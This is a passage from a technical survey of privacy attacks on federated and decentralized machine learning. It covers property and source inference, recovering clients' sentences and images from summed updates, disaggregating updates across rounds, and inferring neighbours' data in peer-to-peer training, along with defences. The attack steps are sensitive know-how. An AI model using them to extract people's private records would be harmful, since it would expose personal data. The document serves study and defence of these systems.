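The models had also trained for 100 local epochs, which encourages overfitting and favours the attacker. When de Carvalho Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of more ordinary federated training, the models reached about 93% accuracy without noise, 80 to 85% at $\varepsilon = 200$, and only 16 to 47% at $\varepsilon = 10$, the setting that had stopped the attacks. Mounting an attack may take little skill. NIST reports that one contestant built a highly successful one with the help of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose language model.

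### Properties and owners

Property inference doesn't require the observer to have anyone's record. Melis, Song and colleagues introduced a version of it for collaborative training in 2019. According to Zari and colleagues' summary, an observer can detect when examples with a certain property enter a client's data, even if the property is unrelated to the model's task. They warn that this could reveal when someone starts seeing a particular kind of doctor.

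The observer needs its own examples, some with the property and some without. It uses the current shared model to compute the updates that batches of each kind would produce, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then applies the classifier to the real updates, round after round. This works because a network's layers respond to many features that the task doesn't need. A model that learns to recognise gender in photographs may also respond to glasses, and its gradients will then differ when the people in a batch wear them.

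Large batches hide a single record better than they hide a property that many records share. In an average over $n$ examples, one record's share shrinks as $1/n$. But if 30% of the examples share a feature that pushes the gradient in some direction, that push stays at 30% of its full strength whatever the batch size. For the same reason, noise that is just enough to hide any one record may leave the property visible.

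In source inference, the observer knows that a record was used in training and tries to find out which client holds it. In a study of several clinics, this might reveal that a patient went to the cancer centre. The server can compare the record's loss under each client's uploaded model. If the losses are 0.9, 0.2 and 1.1, the second client is the likely owner. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) attributes this attack to a malicious server but calls it non-intrusive, while Zhu and colleagues describe the same server as honest-but-curious. "Honest-but-curious" fits better, since the server only reads what it receives.

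The attack is harder when clients have similar data, because the shared model has learned from everyone's records and each client's version responds to them similarly. Bai and colleagues found that this protection weakens when only some clients defend themselves. A defended client's records became hard to tell from records that no client had used, but easier to tell from those of undefended clients, because defended and undefended clients now trained differently. Adding its own defence may therefore help the server work out which records a client owns. Bai and colleagues propose that clients defend themselves in groups instead. In each round, a group's members train on different categories of their data and add noise that cancels out across the group.

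## What the sum of many clients' updates reveals

Many observers never see an individual update. In ordinary federated learning, a client receives only the new shared model, which combines everyone's updates, and secure aggregation limits the server to the same kind of total. A total doesn't show which client's data is whose, and the data is harder to recover from it than from an individual update. But the total still depends on the data, and an observer who has other totals, or part of this one, can subtract them to isolate the contributions of fewer clients.

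### Subtracting one's own update

A client that trains in round $t$ holds the shared parameters $w_t$ it started from. When the server sends out the next version, $w_{t+1}$, the client can work out the round's average update, $G = (w_t - w_{t+1})/\eta$. It also knows its own update $g$, having computed it. If $c$ clients took part with equal weight, their updates add up to $cG$, so the average update of the others is

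$$R = \frac{cG - g}{c-1}$$

Suppose three clients have the updates 4, 7 and 1, and the curious client's own update is 1. The average is 4, so the three updates add up to 12. Subtracting 1 leaves 11, so the other two updates average 5.5. The curious client can't tell whether they were 4 and 7 or 5 and 6. With only two clients, it can compute the other client's update exactly as $R = 2G - g$, where $G$ is the average and $g$ is its own update.

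In FedSGD, averaging over clients is the same as computing one gradient on a larger batch. Four clients with 32 sentences each produce the same average as one client with 128 sentences. The exact attacks on single clients therefore also work on sums, up to the same limits. For example, the mathematics of SPEAR++ would be the same if ten clients had each contributed 15 images to its batches of 150, but the observer would not know which client each image came from.

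A client needs two consecutive versions of the model to isolate the combined update from one round. A hospital in a group of five gets both because it takes part in every round. If a server picks 100 phones out of 100,000 at random each round, a phone that trains in one round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving the next model, so it usually sees only the combined effect of many rounds.

### Images from two consecutive models

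*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, 2025) uses gradient matching to attack as a participating client. The attacker treats all the clients as one big client and searches for a set of images that would produce the round's total update. It doesn't subtract its own update, so its own images should turn up among the reconstructions. If it doesn't know the learning rate or the total number of images, it can try different values until it reconstructs its own images well.

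Each client trained LeNet, a small image classifier, for three steps on the same 16 pictures. The reconstructions were recognisable with two, four and eight clients, but only some were with 16. Giving clients unequal numbers of pictures made little difference, because FedAvg gives every picture the same weight. Extra local steps harmed the attack when there were many clients, because each client's model drifts in its own direction and simulating them as one big client doesn't reproduce that. The extra steps did no harm when Wilson let the attacker simulate each client separately, with the labels already sorted by client. A real attacker doesn't have that sorting, but one that found it could probably do better than these results.

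The setting also favoured the attacker because the attack used the first round of training, when gradients are large, and assumed that the labels were known. Wilson also used two image generators to sharpen the results. One improved the reconstructions' perceptual distance (LPIPS) by 20 to 30% while staying close to the recovered pixels. The other started from a random picture of the right category and gradually changed it to resemble the blurry reconstruction, and the attacker decided by eye when to stop. Its output looks like a photograph, but the fine detail comes from the generator.

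### Sentences from the sum

Text is a better target, because a sentence that reproduces its part of the gradient is almost certainly the right one. Shrikanth and colleagues used this in November 2026 to recover exact sentences from sums that contain more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, where DAGER's span test stops working. Their attacker is honest-but-curious in the usual sense, since it follows the protocol and only reads the models it receives, although they call it malicious in their summary. After subtracting its own update, the attacker repeats three steps.

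1. **Propose.** The attack takes the list of words that the embedding gradient exposes and builds sentences from it, one word at a time. It ranks the possible next words by how well the output layer's gradient matches the model's hidden state, adds a small bonus for fluent text, and keeps the best few partial sentences.
2. **Verify.** It computes the gradient that each proposed sentence would produce and compares it with the sum, word by word. A sentence that really is in the sum should appear there at the same scale for all its words.
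3. **Subtract.** It removes the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the sum and starts again with what is left.

A small example shows why subtraction helps. Suppose a proposed sentence contains "cat" and "sat", and its gradient has the rows $(2, -4)$ and $(6, 2)$ for them. If the sum has $(0.02, -0.04)$ for "cat", the sentence seems to be present at a scale of 0.01. But another client's sentence also contains "sat" and contributes $(-0.01, 0.05)$ to that row, so the sum has $(0.05, 0.07)$, which is not a multiple of $(6, 2)$. Once the attack has found the other sentence and subtracted its contribution, the row becomes $(0.06, 0.02)$, which also matches at a scale of 0.01.

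The attack accepts a sentence only if at least three of its words match at nearly the same scale and one of them is near the end, which rules out sentences that break off too early. In effect, most of the words that confirm a sentence appear in no other remaining sentence, so unusual words such as names make a sentence easier to confirm.

The attack exactly recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences, from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Most of the detailed tests used a smaller case, in which four clients fine-tuned the language model Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences each, cut to 16 tokens. This gave 2,048 tokens in total, against a hidden dimension of 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. The total was 123 with emails from the energy company Enron and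 117 with medical texts. The recovered emails included a street address, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's visit.

The sentences came from the gradient, not from the model's ability to guess plausible text. The attack found no sentences when Shrikanth and colleagues removed the comparison with the output layer from the first step, but it still found 48 when they removed the bonus for fluency instead.

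### Where the text attack stops working

The full attack needs a model with a parallel-residual design, such as Pythia or GPT-J. In these models the first feed-forward layer receives each word's vector before it is mixed with information from neighbouring words, so the attacker can compute the layer's response to every word in advance and solve for the part of the gradient that belongs to each word. The number of different words must not exceed the layer's width, which is 3,072 in Pythia-160M. Repeated words don't count towards this limit, which explains how the attack can handle more than 768 tokens.

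Most language models have a sequential design, so Shrikanth and colleagues also tried a reduced version of the attack that doesn't use this layer. On GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences over twelve tests, and 38 of them were exactly right. When the sum held 512 sentences, it accepted none. On Mistral-7B, a larger model, it recovered seven of 32 short sentences. Sequential models leak less to this attack, but nobody has yet built a version specifically for them.

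Recovery also falls towards zero as the sum grows to include more tokens relative to the hidden dimension. The tests went up to 65,536 tokens. The attack ends when a pass confirms no new sentence, because there is then nothing to subtract.

The claim of 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence is real, holds only for short texts. With emails of up to 48 tokens, the attack recovered everything, but one in five accepted sentences was wrong at 64 tokens and one in three at 96 tokens. An attacker can't fully trust the longer texts, although a text with one wrong word may still reveal a lot.

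Clipping had no effect on recovery, which stayed at 100 of 128. This is expected because clipping shrinks an entire update by one factor, and the attack already estimates the scale of each sentence. Noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. But the verification step requires close matches, as DAGER's yes-or-no test does, so a more tolerant attack like TIGER might still recover some text.

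The attack's success also depends on how the server updates the model. Some servers use an optimiser called FedAdam, which rescales each parameter's change separately. In the first round, this turns an average gradient of $(0.5, -0.002)$ into roughly $(1, -1)$, which removes the relative sizes that the attack needs. The attack recovered nothing when tested against FedAdam, though Shrikanth and colleagues warn that one designed for this optimiser might do better.

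### Why the older attacks scored zero

In the same experiments, three earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences in any setting, even when the sum was well below the token limit. This seems to contradict the results originally reported for them. *DAGER* reports almost perfect recovery of whole batches of up to 128 sentences. Li and Li report that their method, SOMP, beats DAGER on long texts in batches of 16 and still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128.

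Most of the gap comes from how each side ran and scored the attacks. When a model trains on predicting the next word, the last word of a sentence is only ever a target, and DAGER cannot recover it from the part of the gradient it uses. DAGER therefore returns such sentences without their last word. Shrikanth and colleagues count only complete sentences, so DAGER scores zero even if every other word is right. DAGER's main results come from a sentiment task, where the last word is an ordinary input, and they are scored by word overlap, as are Li and Li's.

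Shrikanth and colleagues also limited DAGER's search to ten million steps and counted any run that reached the limit as a failure. They had no original code for SOMP, so they wrote their own version. The third attack, FILM, depends on a model that has memorised its training data, but they ran it on models that had not seen the private texts. Their attack also leads on word-overlap scores in almost all settings, so its advantage is probably real. But the zeros don't mean that a fellow client with an older attack would learn nothing.

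### How secure aggregation hides an update

A server normally has no need to subtract anything, since it receives each update separately. Secure aggregation takes this away from it, using pairwise masks that cancel in the sum. To make a mask, two clients agree on a secret seed, and both expand it with the same pseudorandom generator into a list of random-looking numbers as long as the update. If client $i$ has the update $u_i$ and shares the mask $m_{ij}$ with client $j$, it sends

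$$\tilde u_i = u_i + \sum_{j > i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} m_{ij}$$

For example, clients A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 4. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 25, and B and C share 7.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +10 + 25 | 37 |
| B | 3 | −10 + 7 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −25 − 7 | −28 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Real protocols calculate modulo a large number, as on a clock face, so that a masked value could equally well stand for any update.

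Phones often lose their connection halfway through. If C drops out after A and B have added their masks, the masks they share with C no longer cancel. Clients therefore split their seeds into pieces beforehand and give the pieces to other clients, who can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if C's message was merely late, the server would then hold both the message and the masks that protect it. To prevent this, each client also adds a mask of its own. The helpers reveal a client's shared masks if it dropped out, or its own mask if its message arrived, but never both.

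The protocol guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates. This usually holds even if the server colludes with some of the clients, up to about half of them in most designs, although the server can then subtract the colluders' updates and learn the sum of the rest. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) quotes the designers' description of what this means for a keyboard, in which the server may learn that somebody in the group wrote a certain word, but not who. The guarantee does not limit how much the sum itself reveals, and it covers one round at a time. Google has since moved its keyboard training away from this technique.

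### How much the crowd hides

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, asked how many bits the sum reveals about one client. Their measure, mutual information, is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a single round of FedSGD with $N$ clients and batches of $B$ examples, they prove a limit of the form

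$$I \le \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}$$

Here $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which clients' gradients vary, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. The logarithm is 0.105 with ten clients and 0.010 with 100, so ten times as many clients lower the limit to roughly a tenth. The limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Clients that drop out or collude with the server don't count towards $N$. If two of five hospitals collude, $N$ is 3, and each remaining hospital's update is hidden only among those three.

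Measurements on small image models followed the same pattern. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32, a round revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of colour pictures, and less than 2% for handwritten digits. With FedAvg, a round revealed about the same number of bits, which was less than 0.1% of the information in the client's whole dataset.

Even a small percentage of the information in a batch or dataset can equal the information in a whole picture. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that one of the colour pictures contains 1,403 bits. Five percent of the information in a batch of 32 is then about 2,200 bits, or one and a half pictures' worth, and 0.1% of the information in a dataset of 1,000 pictures is one picture's worth. The measure doesn't distinguish between bits spread thinly over all the pictures and bits that describe one of them completely.

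The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the loss function is smooth, which excludes networks with ReLU. It treats the other clients' updates as random noise around the one under attack. That is plausible for pictures, whose gradients affect nearly every parameter, but much less so for text, because other clients' updates don't hide a word that only one client used. In one test by Shrikanth and colleagues, the attack recovered more than 40% of the sentences exactly from the summed updates of 64 clients, each with eight very short sentences.

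### Entries that only one client changes

The same problem arises wherever updates are sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. Suppose three clients send $(0, 3, 0)$, $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$. The server sees the sum $(3, 3, 0)$. The first entry combines values from two clients, but the second is one client's exact private value, even though the masks worked correctly.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi et al., 2025) deals mainly with malicious servers, which can alter the model so that every client except the victim sends zeros. An honest-but-curious server can't do this, but some entries may be zero for most clients anyway. For example, the gradient of an untied embedding table has zero rows for words a client didn't use, so if only one client used a word, the summed row for that word is that client's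 own. The server can't see directly that an entry came from a single client, but it can test for this, as the text attack does when it looks for rows that one sentence explains completely.

Suimon and colleagues propose letting the server learn an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ clients contributed to it. Each client adds a further set of masks, but only where its update is nonzero. A small group of helpers holds the matching masks, counts the contributors at each position, and returns the masks only where there are at least $t$. If the server lies about the counts, the masks it gets back don't match the ones the clients added, and the entry stays unreadable.

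To make the counting possible, each client tells the server which entries of its update are not zero. Suimon and colleagues consider this harmless, and they apply the method only to selected fully connected layers, which make up 5% to 40% of the update, depending on the model. Revealing the nonzero entries of an embedding table would be harmful, because it would give the server each client's word list.

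### Several rounds undo the hiding

A sum that hides each client's update in one round may reveal it when compared with the sum from another round. In the earlier example, the updates of A, B and C add up to 9. If C misses the next round and the sum of A and B is 5, the server can subtract and conclude that C's update was 4. This is correct only if A's and B's updates barely changed between rounds. The server can do this even when everyone follows the protocol and the masks work in both rounds.

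C doesn't need to be absent for this to work, as long as the groups differ. So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, give the case of three rounds in which a different client is missing each time. With the same updates, the sums are 5, 7 and 6:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 7 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_A \\ u_B \\ u_C \end{pmatrix}$$

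Adding the first and last sums and subtracting the middle one gives $2u_A = 4$, so A's update is 2, and the others follow. In general $S = PU$, where each row of $S$ is one round's sum, each row of $U$ is one client's update, and the participation matrix $P$ has a 1 wherever a client took part in a round. A server that chooses the clients knows $P$, and it can solve for every individual update if $P$ has as many linearly independent rows as there are clients.

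So and colleagues prove that, when the server picks clients at random, $P$ almost always reaches this point after about as many rounds as there are clients. That is about 100 rounds for 100 hospitals, but a million for a million phones, which no training run has. When a handful of hospitals all join every round, the rows of $P$ are identical and the server learns nothing from comparing them. But if one hospital misses a round, the difference between two sums exposes its update.

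### When the server doesn't know who took part

Lam and colleagues removed the assumption that the server knows $P$. Their server receives only the sums and the kind of statistics that operators collect to monitor devices, such as how often each phone trained in each block of ten rounds. Their attack, gradient disaggregation, recovers $P$ one client at a time.

Each client has an attendance record, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per round. If there are more rounds than clients, the sums restrict which records are possible, just as a gradient restricts which word vectors could have produced it. Many lists might still fit, and searching through them all would take far too long. The counts narrow the search, because if a client trained three times in rounds 1 to 10, the solver can ignore every list that doesn't have exactly three ones there. Once the server knows $P$, it solves for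 the updates.

With one client in ten taking part in each round, and the updates held constant, the attack recovered all the records of 1,024 clients from 2,048 rounds. It needed more rounds when statistics were missing, but for 256 clients it succeeded with half of the counts missing once it had 1,024 rounds. Disaggregation also gives the server each client's own update and shows which client sent it, so attacks that fail on large sums work again. For clients with one picture each, gradient matching gave a reconstruction with a signal-to-noise ratio of 36.5 dB from a single client's update, 18.8 dB from the sum of two clients' updates, and 6.1 dB from the sum of 32.

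### Do updates stay the same for long enough?

All of this depends on clients sending nearly the same update again and again, which they don't do in normal training. The shared model changes after every round, which changes the gradients, and the clients' data changes too, as when a phone's owner types new messages. In their main experiments, Lam and colleagues got around this by letting the server send out the same frozen model every round, which means the server was no longer following the protocol.

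They also ran a test with a server that updates the model normally and only watches. It had 100 clients and 200 rounds, and they varied the number of passes, the batch size and the amount of data. Sorting their results by the number of local steps that each client took shows a clear pattern:

| Local steps per round | Attendance records recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
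| 64 or more | 0% |

These figures are for a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.01, the attack usually failed even with few local steps. The earlier FedAvg example used 300 local steps, far beyond the range in which the attack worked.

The evidence from So and colleagues for a realistic case is weaker than it looks. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 40 clients until the model had nearly stopped changing, then solved for each client's model from 40 rounds of sums. The average squared error was 0.17% of the squared size of the client's model, which corresponds to an error of about 4% of the model's size. Late in training, a client may well change its parameters by less than that. The server could then have a good estimate of the client's model but a useless estimate of its update, which is the part that contains the client's data.

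I would therefore treat disaggregation by a purely curious server as a real risk near the end of training, with small learning rates and few local steps, and as a remote risk otherwise. Small groups are at risk even outside these conditions, because the server needs so few rounds that the updates change little in that time.

### Keeping clients together

So and colleagues' defence is to control which clients take part together. They divide the clients into fixed batches of $T$, and the members of a batch either all join a round or all stay out. With eight clients in pairs, for example, the server can choose two of the four pairs each round, which gives six possible groups. The members of a pair always appear together, so the server can never isolate fewer than two clients by adding or subtracting sums. So and colleagues also prove that any selection rule with this guarantee must have this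 batch structure.

The cost is that one missing phone blocks its whole batch. If each phone is unavailable 30% of the time, a batch of three is complete 34% of the time, and a batch of 12 only about 1%. In their test the server wanted 12 of 120 clients in each round, and clients dropped out with probabilities between 10% and 50%. These are the accuracies of an image classifier in percent:

| How the server picks clients | Fewest clients it can isolate | Similar data on all clients | Mostly one category per client |
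|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 64.6 | 45.2 |
| Batches of 3 | 3 | 64.8 | 47.2 |
| Batches of 4 | 4 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| Batches of 6 | 6 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Fixed groups of 12 | 12 | 55.7 | 37.7 |

Batches of up to six did not reduce accuracy here, and they even improved it when clients had different data, because clients got more equal turns. But the defence only limits the server to the sum of one batch, and attacks on small groups can work on a sum of six clients. Wilson's reconstructions were still recognisable with eight. According to Wilson, a server behind secure aggregation could use the same method with two consecutive models and no statistics about devices. If one client in a batch of three colludes with the server, only the other two clients' updates remain mixed together.

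## What neighbours learn in peer-to-peer training

In peer-to-peer training, no party receives everyone's updates, but each participant's neighbours see its update unmasked. Researchers disagree about whether this protects people's data better or worse than federated learning, largely because they compare different observers.

### How models spread through a network

In D-PSGD, all participants (or nodes) start from the same parameters and act in the same rounds. For node $v$ in round $t$, the training step, with gradient $g_v^{\,t}$, is

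$$\tilde w_v^{\,t} = w_v^{\,t} - \eta\, g_v^{\,t}$$

and, once neighbours have swapped these models, the averaging step is

$$w_v^{\,t+1} = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)} \tilde w_u^{\,t}$$

Here $N(v)$ contains $v$ and all its neighbours. Other versions of the protocol use unequal weights, listed for every pair of nodes in a table called the gossip matrix $W$.

An update travels one link per round, and each node on the way reduces its weight by averaging it with other models. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of a chain of nodes, $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_3$ and so on. When $u_5$ sends an update, $u_4$ averages it with two other models, giving it a weight of 1/3. Then $u_3$ and $u_2$ each divide that weight by three, and $u_1$, which has only one neighbour, divides it by two. The update first reaches $u_1$'s model with a weight of 1/54, whereas an update from $u_2$ arrives with a weight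 of 1/2. In federated learning with equal weights, every client's update has the same weight in the global model.

Repeated averaging makes the nodes' models more and more alike until they are the same, a state called consensus. Before consensus, each node's model is biased towards its own data and its neighbours' data.

D-PSGD usually runs on a fixed graph of links. In gossip learning, each node wakes at its own times and sends its model to one random neighbour, which averages it with its own model and trains the result on its own data. The neighbours may also change. In PeerSwap, a node that wakes trades places in the graph with a random neighbour, so each node's neighbours change over time but their number stays the same.

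### Isolating a neighbour's gradient

Gradient inversion needs both the gradient and the parameters at which the client computed it. A neighbour doesn't know these parameters, $w_v^{\,t}$, because it receives only $\tilde w_v^{\,t}$, the model after the step.

But $v$ computed that starting point from the models that it and its neighbours sent in the previous round. An attacker who received all of those models can repeat the calculation and subtract:

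$$g_v^{\,t} = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)} \tilde w_u^{\,t-1} \;-\; \tilde w_v^{\,t}\right)$$

Suppose the model has one parameter and the victim has two neighbours, the attacker and a third node. In one round the victim sends 0.9, the attacker 0.5 and the third node 0.4, so the victim starts the next round from their average, 0.6. In that round the victim sends 0.55. With a learning rate of 0.1, its gradient is (0.6 − 0.55) / 0.1 = 0.5. To calculate this, the attacker needs links to both the victim and the third node, but only for two consecutive rounds.

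Pasquini and colleagues show that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's neighbours can identify them by averaging different sets of the previous round's models and picking the set whose average is closest to the victim's new model. This works because one training step moves a model only slightly. In the example, the victim's old model alone is 0.35 away from its new one. Averaging it with the attacker's model reduces the gap to 0.15, averaging it with the third node's model reduces it to 0.10, and averaging all three reduces it to 0.05, so the attacker picks that set. With a single parameter, a wrong set could come closest by luck, but this is very unlikely with a million parameters.

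The attacker doesn't need the other neighbours' models in the first round, when everyone has the same starting point, or after consensus, when everyone has the same model. In both cases it can use its own model instead.

Once it has the gradient, the attacker is in the same position as a federated server. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images from a batch of 16 small colour pictures this way. The attacker must be linked to all of the victim's neighbours, which would rarely happen by chance in a sparse network. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that current systems let participants choose their neighbours, so a curious node can connect to everyone.

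### Sparse and dense networks

A curious node can also learn something when that condition fails. Pasquini and colleagues trace the leakage to two factors, local generalization and system knowledge. Local generalization means that a node's model fits the data of nearby nodes better than other nodes' data, which makes members of the nearby training sets easier to recognise. System knowledge is what a node gains from receiving many individual models at once. Giving each node more links would reduce local generalization but increase system knowledge.

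They measured local generalization with a membership test that compares a model's prediction errors with a threshold. The networks included a grid in which every node has four neighbours, random graphs of 36 nodes, and a social network of 32 people with an average of 5.74 links. For a fair comparison with federated learning, they used models that overfitted equally. When the models hardly overfitted, a federated client could infer almost nothing from the shared model, but a peer could still identify training examples from its neighbours' models. The peer's advantage shrank as they increased the number of neighbours per node from 3 to 24, and it disappeared at consensus, when all nodes hold the same model.

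System knowledge allows a further attack, called functional marginalization. The attacker treats the victim's model as an average of the victim's own contribution and of models similar to those from the attacker's other neighbours. It then subtracts the others' share:

$$\hat w_v = |N(a)|\,\tilde w_v - \sum_{u \in N(a),\, u \neq v} \tilde w_u$$

where $a$ is the attacker. This works badly early on, when the models differ widely and the other neighbours are a poor guide to what went into the victim's model. It works well once the models are close together but not yet identical. An attacker can estimate how far apart the models are from those it receives, and choose between this attack and the plain one accordingly.

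Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no network layout protects people from a passive participant as well as federated learning does, and that a well-connected node can learn as much as a federated server. Any node might become well connected, so many participants, rather than a single server, could learn that much.

### Reaching nodes further away

These attacks target direct neighbours, but El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* that a node can be vulnerable even if it trusts everyone it connects to. They treat every message as a linear equation whose unknowns are the private values of all the nodes in the network.

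The simplest case is gossip averaging, in which each node starts with one private number and the nodes only average, without any training. Take a line of three nodes, with the attacker at one end:

1. The attacker has the value 3. The middle node has 6 and the far node has 12.
2. In the first round, the middle node sends the attacker its value, 6.
3. The middle node replaces its value with the average of all three, which is 7, and sends this in the second round.
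4. The attacker multiplies 7 by three and subtracts 3 and 6, which leaves 12, the far node's value.

On a longer line, each further round adds one unknown and one equation, so the attacker can eventually solve for every node's value. Other layouts protect some nodes. For example, if two nodes have only the middle node as a neighbour and it gives them equal weights, their values always arrive in equal proportion, and the attacker learns only their sum. The graph and the weights determine whose values an attacker can recover, whatever those values are, so a network operator could work out who is exposed before anyone sends a message.

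Training is harder to attack because each node's gradient changes every round, so new unknowns appear as fast as new equations. El Mrini and colleagues therefore assume that each gradient is a fixed part plus random variation, remove the attacker's own contributions, and find the gradients that best fit all the messages. They then pass these gradients to an existing inversion attack.

On a line of 31 nodes, an attacker at one end recovered recognisable pictures from nodes up to 28 links away. When the nodes trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, the attack worked up to 26 links away. In a historical network of marriages between 15 families in fifteenth-century Florence, most nodes could recover the data of a large share of the others. In random graphs and in a network of Facebook friends, attackers with more direct links could recover data from a larger share of nodes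 (a rank correlation of 0.94). In the Facebook networks, attackers mostly recovered the data of people in their own cluster of friends, and sometimes of people outside it.

The experiments favoured the attacker in several ways. Each node held a single picture, the attacker knew the whole graph and its weights, and training was close to convergence, with learning rates as low as 0.000001. Pictures from the Florentine network counted as recovered above 10 dB, whereas Dimitrov and colleagues required 19 dB for colour pictures. The attack works less well when gradients change quickly, as they do early in ordinary training. The experiments show that distance alone doesn't protect a node, but they don't show that a distant attacker could recover data from a typical training run.

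### Does removing the server help?

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion to Pasquini and colleagues. They calculated how much information about a node's gradient reaches one curious party, averaged over all the nodes it might target. On the assumption that gradients are independent and follow the same normal distribution, they proved an ordering:

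$$I_{\text{server}} \;\ge\; I_{\text{peer}} \;>\; I_{\text{peer, masked}} \;\ge\; I_{\text{server, masked}}$$

Without secure aggregation to hide individual updates, a server sees every gradient, while a peer sees only its neighbours'. In a network of ten nodes with four neighbours each, a peer receives four of the nine other nodes' gradients, so the average leak is four ninths of what a server would get. If every node is linked to every other, a peer learns as much as a server.

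Ji and colleagues compare a peer with a curious server, and point out that people often choose decentralized training because they have no server they can trust, whereas the result from Pasquini and colleagues that most clearly favours federated learning compares a peer with a federated client, who sees only the average. Both can be right, because a typical peer learns less than a curious server but more than a federated client.

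The average also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread across nodes. A node with a curious neighbour exposes its gradient as fully as it would to a server, while nodes further away expose nothing in this calculation. The calculation covers only one exchange, so it leaves out what an attacker can gain by combining many rounds, as El Mrini and colleagues do.

Ji and colleagues also argue that the membership test behind Pasquini and colleagues' measurements is unreliable. When they ran two membership attacks on both kinds of training, the results contradicted each other. This weakens the evidence on membership, but recovering a neighbour's gradient is a calculation that doesn't depend on a membership test.

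*Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) objects that a curious node rarely has as much power as a server, especially when partners keep changing, and that Pasquini and colleagues' approach relies on partial aggregation, which mixes models poorly and so makes them leak more. The first objection is fair for gradient recovery, which requires the attacker to have received models from all of the victim's partners in the previous round. Random partners make that hard to arrange. But the membership attacks need only one round and work whether or not partners change. The second objection is less convincing, because nodes in D-PSGD average all their neighbours' models at once, much as they do in the protocol that Touat and colleagues recommend.

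Touat and colleagues trained networks of up to 150 nodes and compared fixed partners with changing ones. The table gives the range across four datasets, in percent, when each node has two partners at a time.

| | Fixed partners | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of the trained models | 15.8 to 76.4 | 30.4 to 80.9 |
| Accuracy of the membership attack | 72.0 to 98.8 | 67.0 to 94.6 |
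| Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.0 to 91.8 | 2.0 to 20.3 |

Changing partners improved the models and usually reduced the leak, because models from different parts of the network mix faster. Having more partners helped too. On one dataset, ten changing partners gave about the same result as 25 fixed ones, and nodes sent 2.5 times fewer models. The attack was much more successful when nodes held different kinds of data, and changing partners offset only part of that increase. A model that overfitted early stayed vulnerable even after it began to generalise better.

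The attacker in these tests sees every node's model and uses the victim's training records to set the best threshold, so the figures are a worst case for this type of attack. The comparison covered only decentralized networks, so it doesn't settle the argument about federated learning.

### Masks among neighbours

If each neighbourhood used secure aggregation, a node would see only its neighbours' average. Pasquini and colleagues accept that this would stop gradient recovery in most cases, but they found that an attacker who controls two nodes can get around it. One node connects to the victim and some others, and the second connects to the same others but not to the victim. Subtracting the second node's sum from the first's gives the victim's model.

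*Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) examines how often this kind of subtraction works for colluders who cannot influence the network's layout. In random networks where three honest-but-curious colluders had 15 neighbours between them, they recovered at least one neighbour's private value 11.0% of the time, after an average of 8.8 sums each. The size of the rest of the network made no difference.

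Whether colluders can recover an individual value exactly depends on loops in the network. For example, if three colluders each learn one of the sums $A+B$, $B+C$ and $A+C$, together they can solve for all three values. Each colluder is linked to two of the three victims, and these links form a loop of six nodes. Dekker and colleagues prove that if the shortest loop in a network has $2k$ nodes, fewer than $k$ colluders can never recover a value exactly. In a network without loops, such as a tree, no number of colluders can, provided that every colluder with any honest neighbours has at least two. Networks with only long loops are better protected, but their nodes need more rounds to agree.

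A line also has no loops, yet El Mrini and colleagues recovered data from one end of it to almost the other. Their assumptions differ from those of Dekker and colleagues, who let each node's value change whenever it takes its turn and give the colluders no other knowledge. El Mrini and colleagues' attacker knows all the weights and relies on the gradients staying nearly the same, so it can combine equations from different rounds. They report that the attack also survives secure aggregation, because a masked average reveals as much as the attacker would see if its only link were to the node holding that average. A loop-free network is therefore safe only from attackers who can't combine information from different rounds.

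*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on neighbourhoods that also hide the averaging weights. The colluders pool their averages and subtract their own contributions, which leaves each of them with an unknown mixture of the honest nodes' models. The weights are simple fractions such as 1/5, so multiplying by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers, which are the same for every parameter in the model. Lattice reduction, a code-breaking technique, can find small whole numbers that satisfy the equations for all the parameters together.

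The attack needs at least as many colluders as honest nodes in the part of the network under attack, and the colluders must receive different mixtures. If every node is linked to every other with equal weights, all the colluders get the same average, so pooling their observations adds nothing. The table shows how often the attack's list of candidate weights contained all the true ones. Each result comes from 100 random networks with twice as many links as nodes.

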